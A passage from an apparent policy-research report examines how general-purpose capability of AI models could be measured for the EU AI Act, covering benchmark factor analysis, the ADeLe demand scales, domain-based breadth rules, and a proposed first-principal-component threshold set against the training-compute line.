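Krakauer asked whether the general factor, which the paper calls G, has changed over time. The mean correlation of 0.82 across eight benchmarks comes from models of all dates, so Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analyzed each period separately, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Variance explained by PC1 |
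|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 and early 2024 developers were all building larger models and training them on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Developers then began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

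The samples are too small to establish this. With only four models, PC1 would typically explain about 60% of the variance even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, so 64% could easily be chance. The 79% from three models is not much stronger evidence. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too few models for a parallel analysis and calls the apparent second factor in that period only suggestive.

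The two middle periods provide better evidence, because each has seven or eight models and a first component clearly larger than chance would produce. With GPQA Diamond added, that component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the earlier period to 77% in the later one. Krakauer argues that this must be a real divergence, since models released within a few months of one another have little trend to inflate the correlations. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one about six. The earlier models may therefore have differed more in overall level, which would raise the correlations even if abilities were related in the same way in both periods.

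Krakauer's detrending check is more convincing. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date, then repeated the analysis on what was left. Release date accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, detrending reduced PC1's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, but all ten pairwise correlations remained positive, with a mean of 0.71. The general factor is therefore not only an effect of newer models being better. But a straight line cannot fully remove progress that speeds up or levels off, so the 77% probably still includes some of the trend.

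Krakauer also removed PC1 and examined the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, with a mean of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a trade-off between abilities. The arithmetic almost guarantees this result. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on PC1, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not any abilities compete. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), which suggests one group of hard reasoning tests and another of more routine procedures.

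The paper's "most consequential result" is a change in the direction of PC1. On four benchmarks, adding models one by one never rotated it by more than 0.57 degrees. On five, adding DeepSeek-V3 rotated it by 6.4 degrees, which Krakauer presents as a change in what general intelligence means for AI. The effect on scores would be tiny, because the old and new scores would correlate at more than 0.999 if the rotation was towards the second component. The ranking on these five benchmarks was therefore very stable as new models arrived.

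### Separating capability from model size

Model size could inflate a general factor in the same way as release date. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark with tasks such as detecting sarcasm or tracking objects as people swap them. Adjusting for the number of parameters reduced the average correlation between the parts from 0.64 to 0.48. In an ordinary factor analysis, a dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and model size explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Kearns concludes that this factor is largely a proxy for size.

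The proposed alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two steps:

capabilities = w × log(size) + remainder

converted scores = loadings × capabilities + error

The model treats size, capabilities and scores as separate variables, where size can influence capabilities and capabilities influence scores. Kearns also corrects each score for guessing and converts it to log odds, which allows for the S-shaped relationship between size and performance. With this model, Kearns found three main factors instead of the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They resemble simple counting and parsing, reasoning with some feel for language, and keeping track of many steps.

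Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor was an illusion caused by size. But an analysis of the converted scores that left size out found almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so converting the scores, rather than separating out size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The three factors may also correlate with one another, so a general factor could still lie behind them. Including size did improve two statistics that favour simpler models, but it slightly worsened the model's fit to the correlations.

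Kearns then left out each of the 19 parts in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns calibrated the predictions on the lowest-scoring 80% of models and tested them on the top 20%.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model had the smallest error on average and beat principal components on 12 of the 19 parts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). The "unseen" tests were parts of the same benchmark, which makes prediction easier than for an entirely new one. Both methods clearly did far better than size alone, so whatever the components and factors measure, they contain a lot of information that a parameter count does not.

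### Predicting scores on other benchmarks

Predicting scores across different benchmarks is a harder test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. Predictions using two factors were the most accurate, with a median error of 4.6 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested the method on 27 newly released models. They predicted each model's scores using only older models' data and five of its own scores, and the median error rose only slightly, to 4.83 points. This is the best evidence that relationships between benchmarks carry over from one generation of models to the next, at least for a short time. The error is not much larger than the noise in the data, since they note that a change of testing software alone can shift a score by more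 than five points.

The predictions put 92.1% of model pairs in the right order, with a five-point margin allowed on the true scores. Models near a legal threshold may well differ by less than that. A median also doesn't show how bad the worst predictions are.

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tried to predict the scores of held-out models in the same collection, with less encouraging results. It used a standardised error that gives large misses more weight. With 15 of a model's scores revealed, the paper's own method had an error of 0.907, while a standard method had 1.179, about the same as guessing each benchmark's average. The two studies are compatible if most predictions are close and a few are very wrong, but those few would be a concern for a regulator.

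A single capability score also loses some information that could improve predictions. *One Capability or Many?* predicted each of its twelve work benchmarks from the other eleven. Using three factors instead of one reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where a benchmark's total variance is 1. The gain was small but statistically clear, and it also appeared with two, four or five factors. One factor did better when the study used prediction methods based on decision trees, although these methods were less accurate overall. The data therefore support using several factors for prediction, even though the usual rules for counting factors support only one.

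### The dispute over extracted factors

The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival approach based on abilities defined in advance, argues that factor analysis is unsuited to AI. The team says the method works for people because the structure of human abilities changes very slowly and psychologists spent decades assembling diverse tests, and that neither condition holds for AI. Studies have found one, two or three factors, and the team attributes this disagreement mainly to changing populations of models and narrow sets of benchmarks. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, so the published models are not a representative sample of any population.

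Defenders can reply that the disagreement is mostly about the smaller factors. The largest factor has appeared in quite different populations, including the 591 open models that Ilić and Gignac studied and the 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Epoch AI's correlations between categories also support a fairly stable ranking, and the predictions of Zeng and Papailiopoulos support fairly stable scores. None of this evidence shows that a given score will keep the same meaning.

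The ADeLe Team's strongest argument is that factor analysis detects only differences between models. If every model answers all the grammar questions correctly, the scores have no variance, and the analyst has to drop the test because standardising it would mean dividing by zero. The same happens to a test of an ability that every model lacks. Dropping these tests may not matter for ranking the models, but it matters for the AI Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model depends on the range of tasks a model can do, including those that all its competitors can do too.

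The team also argues that language models cannot both have only one to three underlying capabilities and be "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. This objection is weaker, because the two can coexist. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on mathematics problems and 10, 20 and 30 on spatial puzzles that people find just as hard. The scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the differences between the models, yet every model is far worse at the puzzles. A single factor is consistent with jagged abilities as long as the models are jagged in the same way, but a score on that factor will not reveal the weakness they share.

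According to the ADeLe Team, item response theory also depends too much on the population, since its scale shifts with the models and benchmarks used to fit it. A regulator could keep the scale fixed by freezing the set of models and benchmarks, but it would then be comparing new models on the abilities that happened to distinguish old ones. The team instead rates how much of each ability a task demands, so that a model's level does not depend on which other models are included.

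## Measuring breadth domain by domain

Even a strong general factor doesn't show how many kinds of task a model can do, because factor analysis leaves out every test on which all models score the same.

Suppose a tester scores 50 models in ten domains. Every model fails completely in seven of them, so the analysis covers only the other three. Models that do well in one of these three do well in all of them, so a single factor explains nearly all the variance. Even the model that scores highest on this factor can do at most three of the ten kinds of task. If a new model masters one of the seven missing domains, it becomes broader, but this may appear in the analysis only as one model's odd result on one test.

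Some of this information is lost before the analysis starts. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that test designers usually remove questions that everyone or no one can answer, because these don't tell test-takers apart.

### The generality of a single system

The measure that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose uses only one system's results. It starts from ψ(h), the system's success rate on tasks of difficulty h:

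capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

first moment: M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality: Γ = 1 / S

Capability is the area under the success curve. The first moment is larger when more of the successes come on hard tasks. Spread is zero if the system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. It grows as the system fails more easy tasks and solves more hard ones. Three imaginary systems with the same capability show the difference.

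| System | Success rate | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 100% up to difficulty 5, then 0% | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Mixed | 100% up to 3, 50% from 3 to 7, then 0% | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Patchy | 50% up to 10, then 0% | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

The patchy system might solve every task in half the domains and none in the rest. The formula penalises this without a list of domains, because a system that fails a whole domain also fails the easy tasks in it, but the test still has to include those tasks. A rescaled version of the measure runs from −1 to +1, which avoids infinite values. A score of 0 means that a system's success doesn't depend on difficulty. The 48 people who took the letter-series test averaged 0.45.

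High generality also makes a system more predictable. If two systems are both fully general, the more capable one can do everything the other can. Real systems are often less general than this. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on recognising distorted images and found that people and macaques always got more than 60% of the easiest images right, but none of the six neural networks did so consistently.

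The weak point is the difficulty scale, because changing it can change which program ranks as most general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species. When they defined a flower's difficulty by how many similar flowers belonged to other species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they defined it by how many conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the most general was a support vector machine, which works quite differently. The comparison covered a single narrow task, whereas measuring breadth across domains requires a scale on which a translation and a proof can count as equally difficult.

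### How ADeLe works

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), an attempt to build such scales. ADeLe measures a model against written descriptions of what tasks require.

The descriptions are 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more of any ability. Each rubric has levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example questions for each level. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but at level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

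A language model then applies the rubrics to every question. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce 289,944 ratings of 16,108 questions, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and then reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the consensus at 0.86 on average and at least 0.75 on every rubric. GPT-4o therefore applies the rubrics much as people do, though this doesn't show that level 4 on one rubric is as hard as level 4 on another.

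Next, the tester runs a model on the questions and plots its success rate at each level of each demand. When measuring one ability, the tester leaves out questions that demand more of any other ability, since the model might fail those for a different reason. For Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions. The model's ability is the level at which an S-shaped curve fitted to the results crosses 50% success, which was 4.3 in this case.

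The model answered 62% of these questions correctly, but that percentage depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower it to below 40%. The model's success rate at each difficulty level would not change, so its ability score would still be 4.3. A developer or regulator could therefore replace a benchmark with a harder one without automatically lowering every model's ability score.

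The filter does not fully separate abilities, because it keeps questions on which two demands tie. A question at level 4 for both abstraction and logic counts towards both scores, so a model that is weak only in logic will also lose marks for abstraction. This may happen often, because Zhou and colleagues found that ratings for abstraction and logic correlated strongly across their questions.

The last step is to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. The researchers make more accurate predictions by training a small statistical model, called an assessor, on the ratings and one language model's past results.

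The ADeLe Team reported in *Nature* in 2026 that this method predicted success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. Accuracy alone can make a method look better than it is, because always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that succeeds 80% of the time. Burden and colleagues cite a measure that avoids this problem, which is how often the assessor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. This figure is usually at least 85%.

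These results are good evidence that the ratings capture much of what makes questions hard. They are less direct evidence for the ability scores, which a legal test would rely on, because the assessor uses the full set of ratings and not those scores.

Zhou and colleagues produced ability profiles for 15 language models. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic, abstraction and understanding other minds. A measure of breadth that includes mostly reasoning abilities will therefore favour a different kind of model than a measure that also includes knowledge.

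### The framework for the Joint Research Centre

Burden and colleagues use ADeLe to propose a test for whether a model is general-purpose under the AI Act. They interpret the Act's phrase "a wide range of distinct tasks" as competence in several cognitive domains. This helps with deciding how to count tasks. Translating from French and translating from German draw on the same abilities, so a model that does both is no broader than a model that does only one.

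The tester first decides what to assess, including any tools the model may use, since web search or a calculator can greatly extend what the model can do. The tester then excludes models that cannot take instructions for different tasks, which should rule out a chess program or a pure transcription model. Next, the tester measures the remaining models in the four domains introduced earlier (attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; quantitative and logical reasoning). If a model works with both text and speech, its better result counts. Finally, the tester combines the domain scores into one decision.

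The combination can be an average or a count of domains passed. Burden and colleagues consider three averages of n scores:

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

The two imaginary models from the start show how much the choice can matter. Model A is at level 4 in all four domains, while model B is at levels 6, 6, 3 and 1.

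| Rule | A | B | Passes at threshold 3 | Passes at threshold 4 | Passes at threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4 | 4 | both | both | neither |
| Geometric mean | 4 | 3.22 | both | A | neither |
| Harmonic mean | 4 | 2.4 | A | A | neither |
| At least two domains | – | – | both | both | B |
| At least three domains | – | – | both | A | neither |
| All four domains | – | – | A | A | neither |

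Under the arithmetic mean, B's strength in two domains fully offsets its weakness in the others. Improving B's reasoning from level 1 to level 2 would raise its arithmetic mean by only 0.25 but its harmonic mean from 2.4 to 3.4. At threshold 5, the two-domain rule even favours B, the narrower model.

In parts of their analysis, Burden and colleagues score comprehension separately from expression, and logical reasoning separately from quantitative reasoning, which gives six scores instead of four. If each half of B's divided domains has the same score as the whole, the split alone lowers B's arithmetic mean to 3.83, so B no longer passes a threshold of 4.

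### Trying the framework on real models

Burden and colleagues calculated all three averages for 15 language models. Eight of them show the range.

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
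| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 |

The three averages are close for every model, so Burden and colleagues suggest that the simplest, the arithmetic mean, may be good enough. But all 15 models are language models with fairly even profiles. The choice of average would matter most for a specialised model that can also do some other things, such as a programming model that drafts passable letters. A regulator would most need the test for models like this, and the sample contains no clear example.

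The choice of threshold makes much more difference. Burden and colleagues don't recommend a final figure, but they write that 4.0 seems to capture the models people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. In their table, however, GPT-4o fails the 4.0 threshold on all three averages. The distilled model with 14 billion parameters passes, while Llama 3.1, which is 29 times its size, fails. Any definition of general-purpose that includes the small model but excludes GPT-4o probably measures something other than breadth.

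The choice of domains probably explains this. DeepSeek's distilled models learned from a reasoning model, and abstraction and reasoning are two of the four domains. None of the four covers knowledge, where larger models do better. A large model's knowledge of medicine, law and history therefore adds little directly to its score, although it makes the model useful for many more tasks.

Lowering the threshold to 3.0 would include GPT-4o and seven of the other 14 models. It would still exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran ChatGPT in 2023 and was used for essays, programming, translation and much else. To agree with Recital 98, the threshold would have to be at most 1.61, the score of the billion-parameter Llama, which is large enough to meet the recital's size criterion. At 1.61, thirteen of the 15 models would pass.

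Burden and colleagues quote the recital but don't discuss the conflict. They tried thresholds between 3 and 4 "to limit the number of AI models that would be considered GPAI models", a policy aim that the definition in Article 3(63) doesn't support. A threshold of 4.0 would add to the GPAI classification some of the selectivity that the Act reserves for the systemic-risk classification.

A regulator could reject the recital's figure as too generous, since a recital only guides interpretation and a billion parameters is a crude proxy for breadth. The Llama model may well be poor at most of the tasks it attempts. But the regulator would then need a reason to call a particular level of performance competent, other than that it produces a convenient number of models.

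### What level 4 means

Burden and colleagues propose comparing models with people by defining each level by the share of people who can do its tasks. They call this human norming. One person in ten could do level 1 tasks, one in 100 could do level 2 tasks, one in 1,000 could do level 3 tasks, and so on. This would make domains comparable, because a given level would be equally rare among people in every domain.

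It would also make 4.0 a strange threshold for competence. A model would have to succeed half the time at tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do, and hardly any professional could do that in all four domains. Elsewhere, Burden and colleagues describe level 3 as intermediate and suggest a human-normed score of 50% as a possible pass mark, which sounds far more lenient. The scores in their table come from the original scales, which nobody had yet normed, so these descriptions may refer to different things.

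Norming the upper levels is hard, because confirming that one person in 100,000 can do a task would require testing about 100,000 people. Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on easier questions and extrapolating, or recruiting experts for the hardest ones. The choice of people also matters, since a question that few people in the general population can answer may be routine for chemists.

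Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, using published results from five sources, including school tests and the UK Biobank health study. None of these samples represents the whole world, so the researchers described the people tested to language models and asked the models to estimate how the world population would do.

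If the scales worked as intended, each extra level would make success ten times rarer, but the estimated factor was about 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension and expression. Going from level 1 to level 4 would make success nearly 5,000 times rarer in attention but hardly rarer at all in comprehension and expression. A rule requiring level 4 in both domains would be extremely demanding in attention and easy in comprehension and expression, and an average of the two levels would have no clear meaning.

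These factors are very uncertain. Romero and colleagues tested the method by having language models estimate a full sample's results from a subgroup's results. On one set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by only three to four percentage points. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated with the true results at about 0.83, so the language models' adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse. The study gives good reason to doubt that the levels are equal across domains but doesn't yet offer a reliable way to correct them.

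### Who chooses the domains

Burden and colleagues chose their four domains from a list of 14 and accept that another selection could be defensible. They left out planning, social understanding and awareness of one's own uncertainty, among others. They regard the four as a minimum for a general-purpose model. Such a model clearly needs comprehension, but it is less obvious why it needs abstraction more than planning, especially now that people use models as agents for long tasks.

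The list of 14 draws partly on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, which places a general factor at the top, about ten broad abilities below it and more than 70 narrow ones below those. Psychologists developed the theory by applying factor analysis to people's test scores. ADeLe does not depend on a population of models, but its categories partly reflect differences among people. They could therefore omit an ability that almost everyone has to the same degree, even if machines lack it badly.

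Other researchers started from the same theory and reached very different lists. The best known is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". This is a far higher standard than the EU sets for a general-purpose model, but it raises the same questions about breadth. The paper divides cognition into ten domains worth ten points each and adds up the points.

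| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

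Both models tested failed at memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. A factor analysis of the two would have to drop this domain, while the AGI score counts it as ten missing points. The AGI score is therefore the better measure of breadth here.

The list of domains is more debatable. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares it with a standard list of 16 broad human abilities and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws its domains from CHC theory but gives sensory and motor ability half of the total score. So a text-only model that did every purely cognitive task perfectly could score at most 50% on that measure. The same model would lose at least 20 points for vision and hearing under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition,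 and could get full marks under Burden and colleagues' approach.

Hendrycks and colleagues also give 20 of their 100 points to working memory and speed, two concepts that Zhou and colleagues consider "not very insightful for AI systems". Both positions are reasonable for their purposes. Reaction time is useful for comparing a machine with a person, but it has little to do with whether a model can draft a contract and debug a program.

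*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that nobody can quietly drop domains after seeing a system do badly on them, because all ten come from an existing theory. But it distinguishes the theory's independent origin from later choices about how to adapt the tests and weight the domains, which were made for AI and which psychology doesn't settle. In a supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues add that every such classification reflects the culture that produced it. For a legal measure, a public body would have to choose the domains openly and give reasons tied to the law's purpose.

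### Whether strength may offset weakness

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the AGI score is an arithmetic mean, so a gain in one domain can offset a failure in any other. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system scoring 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would still get nine points for speed, and asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new deserves to be called generally intelligent.

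Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system with a total score of 90% could still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Their engine comparison is an argument against their own formula, because in a sum, a weak part doesn't limit what the other parts contribute.

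A stricter average would create the opposite problem by hiding the large improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both models score zero for memory storage, so the geometric mean is zero for both, as is the harmonic mean if a single zero is taken to make the whole zero. Counting the domains in which a model gets at least half the points gives two for GPT-4 and five for GPT-5, which records the improvement without letting a high score in mathematics make up for a low one in memory.

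Weaknesses can also be hard to see because a model works around them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a model that relies on a very long context window instead of storing memories. They regard this as hiding a gap, which is reasonable for a definition modelled on the human mind. But the AI Act's criterion is which tasks a model can do competently, so a workaround that reliably gets the task done should count as competence.

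The Act's wording also favours counting domains over averaging scores across them. Its definition requires competence at a wide range of tasks, and becoming even better at mathematics doesn't widen a model's range. Burden and colleagues suggest three domains out of four as one possible rule, because even the best models are occasionally weak in a domain. At level 4, this rule would classify model A as general-purpose but not model B, which seems right. But they also found that changing the required number by one can reclassify several models.

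## The proposal to set an EU threshold on the first principal component

Counting domains is a suitable way to judge whether a model is general-purpose. To judge whether a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a single score. A regulator would test the model on several benchmarks, combine the results into a score on the first principal component (PC1), and compare it with the score of a reference model. If the model scored at least as high, it would count as having high-impact capabilities.

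The proposal has no official standing. The Joint Research Centre ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 and published their work in October 2025. The editors state that it presents the authors' opinions, not the European Commission's position. Hobbhahn and colleagues also leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models as having systemic risk, although high-impact capabilities are enough for that classification under Article 51.

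### Choosing the benchmarks

The study suggests five criteria for a benchmark, most of them with a rule of thumb.

| Criterion | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|
| Widely accepted | More than 100 citations, or regular use by developers to compare frontier models |
| General | Measures general capability, or adds a skill that the other benchmarks miss |
| Not saturated | The three best models are not all within one percentage point of the maximum |
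| Public | Providers can get every question in a convenient format |
| Affordable | Costs no more than about $1,000 to run, and takes one skilled person no more than three days |

Hobbhahn and colleagues admit that indicators of acceptance, such as citations, are arbitrary and open to cherry-picking. They would leave the final choice to whoever selects the benchmarks, perhaps with advice from a multidisciplinary expert group. Counting citations also favours old benchmarks, which are more likely to have become too easy. HumanEval had 5,561 citations in July 2025, more than any other benchmark in the proposal, but the researchers thought it might no longer distinguish between frontier models.

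The proposed basket has six benchmarks. Four were introduced at the start: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval. The other two test models as agents. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real software bugs, and in MLE-bench it has to do machine-learning engineering. Both are expensive to run, so providers would run only part of each, such as 50 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With 50 tasks, solving one more raises the score by two percentage points.

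The researchers calculated a formula only for the first four benchmarks, so their results don't cover agentic tasks. The basket also leans heavily towards science, mathematics and programming. It contains no test of translation or long-form writing, for example, so a high score is better evidence of a model's level in technical subjects than of its breadth.

### From four scores to a threshold

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the four benchmarks on 33 models, filled in a few missing scores, standardised the scores on each benchmark and calculated the principal components. PC1 explained 69% of the variance, PC2 18% and PC3 6%. The study follows the method of Ruan and colleagues, whereas they had found that PC1 explained nearly 80% of the variance for base models.

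The researchers then rewrote PC1 so that a provider can insert its raw scores, as fractions between 0 and 1:

score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

M is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH level 5 and H on HumanEval.

Subtracting 5.25 makes the average score of the 33 models zero. For GPT-4o, the calculation is:

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

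The study reports 0.99 because it used unrounded weights. The example uses this value as the threshold, and nine of the 33 models reached it, including GPT-4o itself.

Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o arbitrarily as the reference model, as an illustration for February 2025. They write that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. If they had used o1-preview, an early version of o1, only it and o3-mini would have passed the threshold. They leave the regulator to choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds. PCA can rank the models, but it can't determine which of them count as "the most advanced models".

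### Why a plain average does almost as well

On standardised scores, PC1 gives the four benchmarks nearly equal weights: 26.4% for MMLU-Pro, 25.1% each for GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5, and 23.3% for HumanEval. The weights in the formula differ more because they also adjust for the spread of scores on each benchmark. A percentage point on GPQA-diamond counts about 1.65 times as much as one on HumanEval.

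Even so, a plain average of the four raw scores ranks the top 20 models in the same order as PC1, with the same nine at or above GPT-4o. If one model beats another on all four benchmarks, it ranks higher under any positive weights. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if each beats the other on at least one benchmark. Because the benchmarks correlate strongly, few pairs are both split in this way and close enough overall for a modest change in weights to reverse them.

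GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, are one such pair. GPT-4o is 2.1 percentage points ahead on MMLU-Pro and 7.9 ahead on HumanEval, while Qwen is 1.0 ahead on GPQA-diamond and 12.7 ahead on MATH level 5. GPT-4o has a plain average of 63.8% and a PC1 score of 0.99, compared with 64.7% and 1.11 for Qwen. On either measure, only Qwen would pass a threshold set between the two models' scores, but a formula that gave more weight to programming could reverse the result.

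Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a version for a regulator that wants the simplest reasonable approach. It puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and either takes the weights from PCA or lets the regulator set them, perhaps with expert advice. Fixed equal weights also suit a legal rule because they don't change when the set of models changes. The regulator would have to defend them as its own choice, although PCA gave almost the same weights in this example.

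### Testing in stages

To save money, the study proposes testing in three steps. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro stops there and is presumed not to have high-impact capabilities. The others take GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%. Only models that pass this step take the remaining benchmarks and receive a combined score. The study presents these percentages as illustrative.

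In the proposal's table, testing would stop after MMLU-Pro for 19 of the 33 models. The next step doesn't make clear whether testing stops if a model misses either minimum or only if it misses both. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, scored 35.9% on GPQA-diamond and 45.2% on MATH level 5, so its testing would stop under one reading and continue under the other. The same is true of Claude 3 Opus, which scored 44.4% and 37.7%. Testing would continue under both readings for all nine models that reached GPT-4o's score, so the early steps would not have wrongly excluded any of them.

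A companion study on safety benchmarks, edited by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), recommends reserving the more rigorous and expensive safety tests for models that reach a set capability threshold or will be used in high-risk domains. A combined score could therefore determine how much safety testing a model gets, even if it never determined the model's legal class.

### Where the score and the compute line disagree

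The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. For three of the models in the table, the developers have published enough information to check whether the model exceeds that threshold.

- Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), nearly four times the line.
- The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion training tokens. For 72 billion parameters, the six-times formula gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth below the line.
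- DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). With 14.8 trillion tokens, this comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the line.

The Qwen figure leaves out the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the Commission's guidelines generally count. The omission is unlikely to change the result. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so the team would have needed to generate about 15 trillion tokens with a model of the same size to reach the threshold.

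For most of the other models, Epoch AI has published estimates.

| Model | PC1 score | Reaches GPT-4o's score | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Above the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.11 | yes | probably below 1 | probably not |
| o1-mini | 2.53 | yes | probably below 1 | probably not |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.10 | yes | 1.6 (estimate) | probably |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | yes | 0.33 | no |
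| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | yes | 3.6 (estimate) | probably |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | yes | 0.78 | no |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | reference model | 3.8 (estimate) | probably |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.94 | no | 2.1 (estimate) | probably |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | no | 3.8 | yes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.49 | no | 1.6 (estimate) | probably |

The two measures disagree on seven of these ten models. Four models reach GPT-4o's score with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and three exceed 10²⁵ FLOP without reaching that score. The measures would agree more often across all 33 models, because most of the weaker models are small and fall below both thresholds.

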